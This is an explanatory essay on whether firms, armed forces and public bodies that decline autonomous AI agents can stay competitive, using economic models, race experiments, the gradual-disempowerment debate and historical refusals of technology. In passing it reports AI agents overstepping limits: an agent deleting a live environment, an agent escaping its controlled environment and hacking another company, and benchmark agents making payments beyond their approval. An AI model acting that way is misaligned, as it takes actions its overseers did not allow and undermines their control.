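# Can organisations that decline to deploy autonomous AI agents stay competitive?

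## What does it mean to decline autonomous AI agents and stay competitive?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting on software or equipment without a human approving each step. In March 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described firms letting agents send emails, move files and change live systems. Some firms, armed forces and governments hold back because they judge agents unsafe, and some incidents support this judgment. At Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing company, an agent with misconfigured permissions deleted and recreated a live environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

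Restraint here means choosing, for safety reasons, to refuse, limit or delay autonomous agents that the organisation would otherwise use. A company that skips agents because it has no use for them or can't afford them is not showing restraint, so its performance is little evidence of how much caution hurts competitiveness. Rivals may not hold back, and whether restraint can last in that situation depends partly on economics and partly on strategy.

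### Agents and supervised AI

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. To count agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it act, even if it waits for permission every time. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI", which generally refers to several co-ordinated agents working over long periods with little supervision.

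These differences affect how to read adoption figures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure does not measure how many let agents act without approval. The Index itself covers 30 products that met four criteria: they work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in their environment, and cope with loosely worded instructions. It uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop.

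A developer can choose how much autonomy an agent has without changing how capable it is. For example, a capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, their paper, sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If the task is to understand the economic impact of generative AI, an operator plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator agrees a plan with the agent, and the two work on separate parts in parallel. A consultant gives opinions when the agent asks for them, while the agent plans and does the research. Supervised AI, which drafts, suggests or analyses while a person decides and acts, belongs at the operator end. Autonomy in the sense used here starts roughly where the agent carries out its own share of the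 work.

A firm could use the same model to pay suppliers' invoices under supervision or autonomously; the difference is who releases the money. In the supervised version, the model matches each invoice to its purchase order. If a supplier has billed for twelve chairs when the firm ordered ten, the model drafts a query, which a clerk reads and sends. The clerk later releases the money. In the autonomous version, the clerk gives the agent access to the mailbox, ledger and bank account, and a goal such as paying every valid invoice by its due date. The agent does the matching, writes to the supplier, waits for a corrected invoice, pays it and updates the ledger. The clerk looks at a log on Friday.

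That line is easier to define than to enforce in software. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, required agents to obtain approval through a review queue before making certain payments, but they could still pay without it, and sometimes did. In one attempt, Google's Gemini model treated a revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800, when the approval on file covered $43,650. The benchmark gave zero credit to 41 attempts with approval failures, some as small as a payment $20.47 below the approved sum. A firm in that position has an autonomous agent with an instruction to ask first, though it believes it has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The agent is supervised only if it cannot act until someone approves.

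### Four forms of restraint

An organisation that refuses outright keeps AI out of the work altogether, including drafting tools. This form of refusal gives up the most, because it loses the gains from supervised AI as well as those from agents. *MADP* (2026), a paper on automated document processing, gives a rough idea of the proportions. It estimates that handling 100,000 invoices takes 23 full-time staff by hand, but only 7 if AI reads the invoices and people check the 15% that the system flags. Accuracy is 98.5% with those checks and 85% without them. These are modelled scenarios, and even the fully automatic one covers only reading documents, not paying invoices. Still, supervised AI removes 16 of the 23 posts, so a firm that refuses only to drop the human check gives up a saving of at most seven posts.

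Many organisations stop at that point and use only supervised AI. Until recently they could do so by keeping the default settings. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 73% of the actions its models took through its public API had a human in the loop in some way. In Claude Code, its coding agent, users had to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that since August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated check instead of the user's approval. In October the company extended this default to most of its apps on those plans. Administrators can still switch off auto mode in Claude Code, but a firm on a Team plan now has to opt in to having a person approve each step.

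Of the ways to decline autonomous agents, government security experts recommend confining them to low-stakes work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the invoice example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, and can then alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's trusted identity.

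Businesses seem to be doing something similar voluntarily. Business Standard reports that in a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys, which sells IT services, and the research firm HfS, almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Some U.S. banks are also tightening their limits on agents (Reuters, *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026).

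The remaining form is delay, in which an organisation expects to adopt agents eventually but waits for better evidence, better safeguards or lessons from others' mistakes. It gains the option value of waiting, which is the benefit of learning more before making a decision that is hard to reverse. Its losses depend on how long it waits and how hard it is to catch up, both of which are difficult to know in advance. In practice, organisations mix these forms. A hospital might refuse agents in prescribing, confine them to appointment reminders, and plan to reconsider in two years.

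### What counts as competitive

For a firm, staying competitive means at least surviving. Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, wrote that people who call a company uncompetitive mean that its market position is unsustainable and that it will cease to exist unless it improves. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms need positive profits to survive, but not the largest possible profits. He added that firms are measured against their actual competitors, not hypothetical perfect ones, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". In the Infosys survey, only 16% of enterprises reported deploying agents across the whole business, so a cautious firm in 2026 probably does not yet face many rivals that have automated everything they could.

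Owners usually want a firm to do more than survive. They may also judge it by its profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs, or by its market share. A firm can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might lose market share but keep its margin by serving a shrinking group of loyal customers.

An armed force is competitive if it can win a war or, better, deter one. It has no yearly accounts to reveal its weaknesses, so it may discover them only in combat. A public body, such as a tax office, is competitive if it delivers good results for its budget. Krugman's observation that countries "do not go out of business" also applies to most public bodies. When a tax office falls behind, taxpayers wait longer and it perhaps loses funds or political support, but it rarely closes. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, funds, security or influence that an organisation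 suffers when rivals adopt something it does not. This pressure therefore affects the three kinds of organisation in different ways.

### An accounting test for firms

For firms it is possible to be more exact. The following test is a home-made device for this question and not an established result in economics. It uses four quantities, each a share of the firm's annual revenue:

- *g* is the cost saving that the firm forgoes by declining agents.
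- *h* is the expected loss from agent failures that it avoids.
- *q* is the premium that customers pay for its caution.
- *r* is the profit margin that it can give up.

Restraint costs nothing if *g* ≤ *h* + *q*. It is survivable if *g* ≤ *h* + *q* + *r*.

Suppose that *g* is 4%, *h* is 1%, *q* is 0.5% and *r* is 5%. Avoided failures and the customers' premium are together worth 1.5% of revenue, so restraint has a net cost of 2.5%. The firm can survive by covering that from its 5% margin, but it gives up half the margin to do so.

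The cautious firm's margin falls only when its rivals start cutting prices. Until then, it just misses a gain. A rival that adopts agents saves 4 points, loses 1 to failures, and raises its margin from 5% to 8%. If competition then lowers prices by the full 3 points, the adopters are back at 5%. The cautious firm has to match the cut without the saving, and its premium returns only half a point, which leaves it with 2.5%. (This ignores the small change in revenue itself.) If prices adjust slowly, the firm may have years before it bears the full loss.

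Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | *g* | *h* | *q* | *r* | Net cost of restraint | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Thinner margin | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% | −0.5% |
| More capable, safer agents | 8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 7% | −2% |
| Riskier work | 4% | 4% | 0.5% | 5% | −0.5% | 5.5% |

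The quantity *g* depends on what the firm does instead. If the firm already uses supervised AI, *g* is only the extra saving from removing the person who supervises it. Estimates of *g* are also easy to get wrong. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that economists who measured productivity gains from AI have largely studied it as a tool that people use. Estimates can also credit agents with an advantage that their adopters already had, which is called a selection effect. If well-run firms adopt agents first, they will outperform the others, but they would have done so without agents.

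The quantity *h* is an average, so it doesn't distinguish rare large losses from frequent small ones. A 2% yearly chance of losing half a year's revenue gives an *h* of 1%, and so do small errors that cost 1% of revenue every year. A firm with a 5% margin can absorb the small errors, but the large loss might bankrupt it, so it has good reason to value caution at more than *h*.

*h* also leaves out harm to other people. If an agent leaks customers' medical records, the customers bear much of the damage, and the firm counts only the part that comes back to it in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The rest is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Where externalities are large, restraint can benefit society overall and still look like a loss to the firm.

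Rivals' choices can erode *r*, sometimes with a result that nobody wants. Suppose two insurers both think agents are unsafe. Each can win customers by adopting agents if the other holds back, and will lose customers by holding back if the other adopts. So both adopt, keep roughly the customers they had, and now carry the risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would do better if none defected. Not every race to adopt is a prisoner's dilemma. If agents turn out to be cheap and reliable, both insurers may be glad they switched.

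The test does not apply directly to armed forces or public bodies, which have no profit margin, though they too must weigh forgone gains against avoided failures. For firms, the answer depends on the size of these four quantities and how they change. Better agents should raise *g*. They may lower *h* by making fewer mistakes, or raise it if firms respond by trusting them with more. *q* can last only while customers can tell a cautious firm from a careless one, and *r* shrinks whenever rivals pass on their savings. In the worked example, a rise in *g* from 4% to 6.5% would be enough to use up the whole margin if nothing else changed.

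## Why might competition force cautious organisations to adopt?

In the accounting test, a cautious firm gets into trouble when its rivals pass their savings on to customers. Some writers make the stronger claim that competition will eventually force almost every organisation to hand work over to AI, including those that consider it unsafe. The arguments for this claim rest on different assumptions, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

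### Organisations that delegate may outgrow the rest

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape how AI develops. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also hold for ideas, products or firms.

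Hendrycks's argument is mostly about AI agents themselves, but his scenario starts with the organisations that use them. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, firms drop the checks to save money. Later they give agents open-ended goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. He writes that companies and countries that resist will "simply be outcompeted". He expects the same pressure on those who adopt agents but limit them strictly, because an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only to avoid getting caught.

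The first two conditions clearly hold for organisations. Firms differ in how much they delegate, they mostly run this year as they ran last year, and they copy rivals that do well. The third condition is doubtful because it requires delegating firms to grow faster even after paying for their agents' mistakes. Hendrycks supports it with a scenario he calls speculative, not with data on firms. He therefore argues only that if delegation makes firms grow faster, it will spread, even if nobody wants a world in which everyone delegates.

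*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from firms to whole societies. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and states in small steps, without any sudden takeover by AI. The paper argues that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's labour and thought. If AI supplies both, that reason disappears, and strikes, boycotts and votes lose some of their force.

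Competition between firms creates economic pressure to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind, perhaps until they are no longer viable. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social contributions, which have few equivalents for AI.

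They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. If a cautious organisation's rivals no longer train junior staff, the skilled people it needs in order to work without agents may become scarcer and more expensive every year.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of lost consumer demand rather than safety, in which AI systems never fail. Firms have a reason to hold back because the workers they lay off are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine whether firms that fully understand this can stop themselves.

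The model has identical firms in one industry, each with the same number of tasks, and four main quantities:

- *s* is the saving from automating one task, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of AI *c*.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses for each automated task. It equals λ(1 − η)*w*, where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products and η is the share of lost wages that laid-off workers recover through new jobs or benefits.
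- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* measures friction, meaning how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more.

Suppose that firm *i* automates a share α*ᵢ* of its *L* tasks, and that the average share across all firms is ᾱ. Its profit is

π*ᵢ* = Π₀ + *L*(*s*α*ᵢ* − *ℓ*ᾱ − ½*k*α*ᵢ*²)

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates. The firm keeps all of its own saving. The loss of demand, however, depends on the average, and one firm's decision moves the average by only 1/*N* as much. Automating slightly more therefore changes its profit, per task, by *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *k*α*ᵢ*. Rivals' choices do not appear in this expression. They affect how much the firm earns, but not which choice earns it the most. If *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, some automation is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do.

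For example, let the wage be 1, the cost of AI 0.7, λ 0.8, η 0.3 and *N* 10, with no friction (*k* = 0). Then *s* is 0.3 and *ℓ* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.56. Each firm bears a tenth of the damage it does to demand, or 0.056. The table gives the change in one firm's profit per task.

| | The other nine restrain | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm restrains | 0 | −0.504 |
| The firm automates | +0.244 | −0.26 |

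In either column, the firm gains 0.244 by automating. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up 0.26 worse off than if none had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that holds back on principle does worst, because it saves nothing and still loses customers when its rivals lay off workers. Friction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With *k* = 1, each firm automates 24.4% of its tasks, although the ten together would still do best by automating none.

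More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 0.56, so it would not automate, but with two firms, each would gain 0.02 by automating. The firms could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and they can't easily see how much their rivals have automated.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour taxing each automated task by the amount of damage it does to other firms, which is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.504 in the example. The tax turns the gain of 0.244 into a loss of 0.26, so no firm automates. A universal basic income would not stop firms from automating, because it adds the same amount to demand whatever they choose. A tax on profits also fails, because it reduces the profit from automating and from not automating in the same proportion. They concede that a country that taxed automation alone might push it abroad.

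How serious this trap is depends mostly on λ and η. A λ of 0.8 is reasonable for a whole economy but too high for a single industry, since bank clerks don't spend most of their wages on banking. If λ is 0.05, *ℓ* falls to 0.035, and all ten firms gain from automating while most of the lost spending hits other industries. If laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, η rises above 1 and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think past experience points to an η below 1, but they describe a vulnerability and don't claim that firms are already caught in the trap.

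### A race in which speed is risky

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play companies in a technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

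The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner that had played unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything, including its earlier earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds it had played unsafely multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that finished behind kept its small earnings and faced no such risk.

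These rules give the following expected payoffs to the first company named, in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If constant racing carries a 10% risk of a setback, two companies that always race do slightly better than two that never race, so there is no dilemma. At 60%, constant racing looks unattractive against a rival that always plays safely. But a company can finish half a step ahead of that rival by playing unsafely in one round and safely in the other eight. This carries only about a 7% risk of a setback and has an expected payoff of 103. A company that always plays safely can therefore lose the whole prize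 to a rival that is only slightly less careful.

A cautious company can defend itself by starting safe and then copying its rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han compared this strategy with always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and starting unsafe and then copying. At 90%, cautious copying is the only equilibrium, meaning that no company gains by changing strategy alone. At the two lower levels, all the equilibrium strategies start with an unsafe move.

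Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The clearest pattern they found afterwards was that people answered unsafe play with unsafe play. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were ahead seemed to take fewer risks and those behind more, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

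These later findings are hypotheses that still need to be tested in another experiment. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some participants might have chosen the faster option even without a rival.

Caution can become unprofitable as the number of rivals grows. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game for up to five companies. The companies share a fixed benefit in each round, and safe companies also pay a fixed cost. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 per round in a group of two, nothing in a group of four, and −0.2 in a group of five. This resembles the thin-margin case in the accounting test. When language models played the game, their unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. That is weak evidence about firms, though, since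 the models could often recall the rules but not keep track of the race.

### When the game is not a prisoner's dilemma

Whether an organisation loses by holding back depends on the payoffs, and fairly small changes to them can reverse the result. Conitzer (2026) makes this point in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* by varying a single number. He writes about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, but the same payoffs can describe two organisations considering risky agents.

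Two players can each go ahead or hold back. Going ahead gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage of *r* to both. If the risks add up, going ahead changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so it is the dominant choice whenever *r* is below 1. If both go ahead, each suffers damage of 2*r* and ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than the 0 they would get from mutual restraint only if *r* is above ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* lies between ½ and 1.

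Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which risks don't accumulate with each launch. The technology might be either disastrous or harmless, and if it is disastrous, one launch is enough to cause the disaster. A player whose rival has already launched then adds no danger by launching too.

| Damage *r* | If risks add up | If risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both go ahead and gain | Both go ahead and gain |
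| Between ½ and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both go ahead and gain |
| Above 1 | Holding back is dominant | Each does best by matching the other |

For the bottom right-hand case, Conitzer imagines two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one has lit them, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. People often argue for going ahead because a rival will do so anyway, and he thinks this case fits that argument better than the prisoner's dilemma does. It is also more hopeful, because each side wants to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by breaking a promise to hold back even if the other side kept it.

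In many business failures, however, the firm that deployed the agent bears the loss, as when an agent pays a false invoice. Using the numbers from the layoff model, suppose an agent saves 0.3 per task and causes expected damage of 0.56 through its own errors. If ten firms share that damage equally, the payoffs are the same as before and everyone adopts. If the adopter pays for all of it, adopting costs the firm 0.26 per task whatever its rivals do, so it is better off declining. In this simple setting, restraint is dominated only when the saving exceeds the adopter's share of the damage.

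Firms decide whether to deploy autonomous agents based on the damage they expect the agents to cause. If ten firms make honest but imprecise estimates of that damage, the most optimistic firm will probably adopt first. The others must then compete with its lower prices until something goes wrong, which could take years if failures are rare.

A large prize can also outweigh a risk that falls entirely on the adopter, as it does in the race experiment at the 60% level, where finishing half a step ahead earns 50 more than a tie. If the two companies split the 100 equally whoever finished first, a single unsafe move would earn 56.4 at that level, less than the 59 from playing safe throughout. Caution therefore loses in this game only if a rival can gain a great deal from a small lead. Most markets are probably more forgiving. An accounting firm that is slightly slower than its rival loses some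 clients but not all of them.

Being first can give a firm a lasting advantage even if it does not win the entire market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can launch an AI product now or later. An early launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can run tests and watch its rival. If launching first brings a large enough market share, both firms may launch early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. Sometimes they do so only because each expects the other to.

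But Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem, in which each firm waits for the other to experiment. For a given first-mover advantage, the market goes from premature launches to too few launches as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. When the risk is higher still, neither firm launches early, which is also best for their joint profit.

The firms in this model develop AI. A firm that only buys agents probably gains less from adopting early, because a latecomer can buy the same product or perhaps a better version. Early adopters would probably still have some advantage, because they would have more experience and more data about their own work.

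### How quickly would cautious firms disappear?

Even if delegating work to agents is profitable, competition may eliminate cautious firms only slowly, because, as Alchian pointed out, firms can survive without maximising their profits. If cautious firms start with half of a market and grow by 2% a year, while firms that use agents grow by 5%, the cautious firms still have 43% of the market after 10 years and 33% after 25. By then they are also 64% larger than when they started. Most of their managers would probably not feel competitive pressure to adopt agents during that time.

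Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology, in which users left Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals. This selection was also slow. Microsoft's monopoly protected the browser, and the company retired it only in 2022. A dominant market position, like a profit margin, can keep a weaker competitor in the market for a long time.

This could happen faster if agents improve so quickly that the gap becomes much larger. If delegating firms grew by 22% a year instead of 5%, the cautious firms' share would fall to 14% in ten years. Managers may also copy successful rivals long before their own firms are in danger, in which case the firms survive but abandon their restraint.

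The speed of copying depends on how strongly people react to differences in payoff. In the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their experiment, a player compares payoffs with another player and may then switch strategy. A player who is 10 points behind almost certainly switches in the version with strong selection, but has only about a 52% chance of switching in the version that best fits the data. Real firms have consultants and impatient shareholders, so they may copy faster than people in an online experiment, but they may not always copy the most profitable strategy.

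### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues go beyond claiming that cautious firms lose sales, and their argument has drawn broader objections. The economist Tyler Cowen made several, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI, with plenty of checks and balances, and he sees no good argument that AIs will collude against humans.

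Mowshowitz replies that competition is enough for the argument to hold, even without collusion. Each owner gets better results by letting an AI act without waiting for approval, so owners who insist on approving everything lose to those who don't. He accepts that humans never steered the world as a single body, but says that economies and governments depended on their co-operation and broke down when they failed people too badly. Kulveit's later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, similarly describes the core of the paper as the claim that social systems serve people mainly because people are useful to them, and that we should expect this to weaken when human thinking is no longer useful.

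This answer seems good on collusion but weaker on ownership. If AIs reliably do what their owners want, the owners can still tell them to stop, and it is not obvious why they would let their influence decline. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, credits the paper with a useful view of competitive dynamics. But it is unclear whether those dynamics would disempower people whose AIs are obedient, or whether the danger comes from disobedient AIs and from a few owners with too much power. Owners might knowingly give up control for wealth. A board could accept that it no longer understands its company's decisions as long as profits are high, and each board that does so makes it harder for the next one to refuse. This is plausible, but it depends on unsupervised agents being much more profitable than supervised ones.

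Another objection is that people would see the problem coming and act together to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressures in one system affect others. For instance, voters might want the state to protect human work, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. This would make co-ordination difficult, but it doesn't show that co-ordination must fail. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented co-ordination could stop natural selection from taking over. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing revenue from AI and requiring human oversight of key decisions. Mowshowitz supports trying the tax, but expects oversight rules to be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from competition between jurisdictions.

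## What happened to those who refused useful technologies in the past?

If restraint is as damaging under competition as these arguments suggest, many organisations that refused a useful technology should have lost to rivals that used it. Some did, but others did well for decades, and one famous refusal probably never happened. Most refusers held back because of status, religion or cost, so their cases are better evidence about the consequences of refusing than about how firmly an organisation will hold to a safety concern.

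### Armies that neglected guns

Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan a standard example of a society that abandoned a superior weapon. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review, summarises the story. Portuguese sailors brought the first guns to Japan in 1543, during a civil war. By 1575 a single army could field 10,000 gunners, and about twenty years later the Japanese took 40,000 to Korea. From 1603, Japan's new rulers, the Tokugawa shogunate, made gun-making a state monopoly and allowed very little of it. Perrin thought the main reason was resentment among the samurai, who had trained for years with the sword and now faced peasants who could shoot them after brief practice. The restrictions lasted until 1853, when an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived and Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons.

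Japanese historians reject much of this account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) uses their archival work to show that guns remained common, especially in villages. In the parts of the Kumamoto domain that its lord surveyed, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the samurai only 200. A 1588 decree ordered villagers to hand over their firearms, but officials cared mostly about who carried swords, which marked the warrior class. Villagers kept their guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. By informal agreement, lords and villagers did not shoot at each other, even during most uprisings.

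Japanese gun-making shrank, and its designs fell behind European ones. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes historians who disagree about the cause. Peter Lorge argues that peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth credits the shogunate's deliberate control of the gunsmiths. The shogunate's control stopped most rival lords from rearming. But the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and then set up a gun works that operated until the nineteenth century, according to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism.

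Japan kept its guns but mostly stopped improving them. It could do this for about 250 years because it was at peace and almost closed to foreigners. Watt doubted that such a case could prove Perrin's larger claim that people can control technology if they choose to.

The Mamluks, a cavalry class that ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250, disliked guns for similar reasons but had a well-armed neighbour. David Ayalon argued in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956) that they accepted cannon for sieges but left handguns to low-status troops, because a horseman could not use one without giving up the skills that defined his rank. The Ottomans gave handguns to their best infantry and defeated the Mamluks in Syria in August 1516 and outside Cairo in January 1517, ending the Mamluk state. Later historians think Ayalon exaggerated the Mamluks' reluctance, and a Mamluk governor's defection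 in the first battle also helped the Ottomans.

In the early 1850s, the Austrian army considered Prussia's breech-loading rifle and turned it down, partly for fear that soldiers who could fire so fast would waste their ammunition. In 1866, Austria fought a seven-week war against Prussia, whose infantry could fire several times as fast as Austria's. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, roughly half of them as prisoners, while Prussia lost about 9,000.

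Austria's rifles were only part of the reason it lost to Prussia in 1866. In *The Austro-Prussian War* (1996), Geoffrey Wawro also blames Austria's generals and their habit of sending dense columns on bayonet charges. France had a better rifle than Prussia in 1870 and still lost. Austria began converting its rifles to breech-loaders within about a year of its defeat. Its delay in adopting them contributed to its loss of influence in Germany, but it survived as a great power.

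### The American renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop and stockpile biological weapons, without waiting for a treaty. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) explains why. Officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, since germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. This last reason is close to restraint as defined here, but officials also believed the country was giving up very little.

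The Soviet Union did not follow the United States in giving up biological weapons. It signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better. In 1979, anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, according to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994).

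The United States suffered no known military loss from its decision, and the people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were the Soviet Union's own citizens. This suggests that one-sided restraint can be safe when the side that refuses has a good substitute, but also that a sincere example may not persuade a rival who can't check it.

### Amish businesses and Amish farms

The Amish are a Christian community in North America whose rules vary between church districts of 25 to 35 households. *Amish enterprise* (Kraybill, Nolt and Wesner, 2010) draws on interviews with 161 Amish business owners in 23 settlements. Most districts forbid members to own motor vehicles or computers or to use grid electricity, and they restrict telephones. The reasons are religious, chiefly humility and separation from the world. The church can excommunicate members who break its rules, so a business's Amish competitors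 observe these limits, while its outside competitors do not.

Kraybill and colleagues counted about 9,000 Amish enterprises, of which fewer than 10% fail in their first five years, compared with about half of small American businesses. CNNMoney's *Why Amish businesses don't fail* (2010) reports failure rates between 2.6% and 4.2% in several settlements that Kraybill examined. The comparison probably overstates how well Amish firms do, because three church trustees can take over a struggling firm's management and finances, which prevents some bankruptcies. Kraybill and Wesner (2011) also concede in *Sources of enterprise success in Amish communities* that their methods do not let them track firms over long periods.

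Still, Amish firms survive, and several things may explain why. Owners replace the electric motors in factory-made saws and drills with hydraulic or air-driven ones powered by a diesel engine. They hire outsiders to drive them, and some larger firms pay outside companies to handle payroll and inventory by computer. Their labour costs are low because the community covers much of its members' medical care and support in old age. In the accounting test, an Amish owner forgoes the saving *g* but has other savings that most rivals lack.

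About a third of Amish enterprises sell mainly to other Amish, who need buggies and gas appliances that few other firms make. But another third sell only to outsiders, so a protected market can't fully explain the success of Amish firms. These firms also stay small. Conservative groups informally limit a firm to five or six employees, and even the more liberal ones consider more than 30 too many. A firm that size can do well making furniture but not cars.

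The Amish fared worse in farming. For much of the twentieth century, the great majority of Amish households lived off small farms worked with horses. These farms could not compete with mechanised ones, and many young people could not afford the land and cattle to start. By 2009, more than half of households earned their main income outside farming. The Amish have nevertheless thrived as a community. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* cites growth from about 178,000 people in 2000 to 411,000 in 2025. They kept most of their rules and changed their occupation, but an ordinary company could do the same only by moving into a different business.

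### How long late adopters had

Even where a technology was clearly better, companies often had decades to adopt it. Paul David showed this for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

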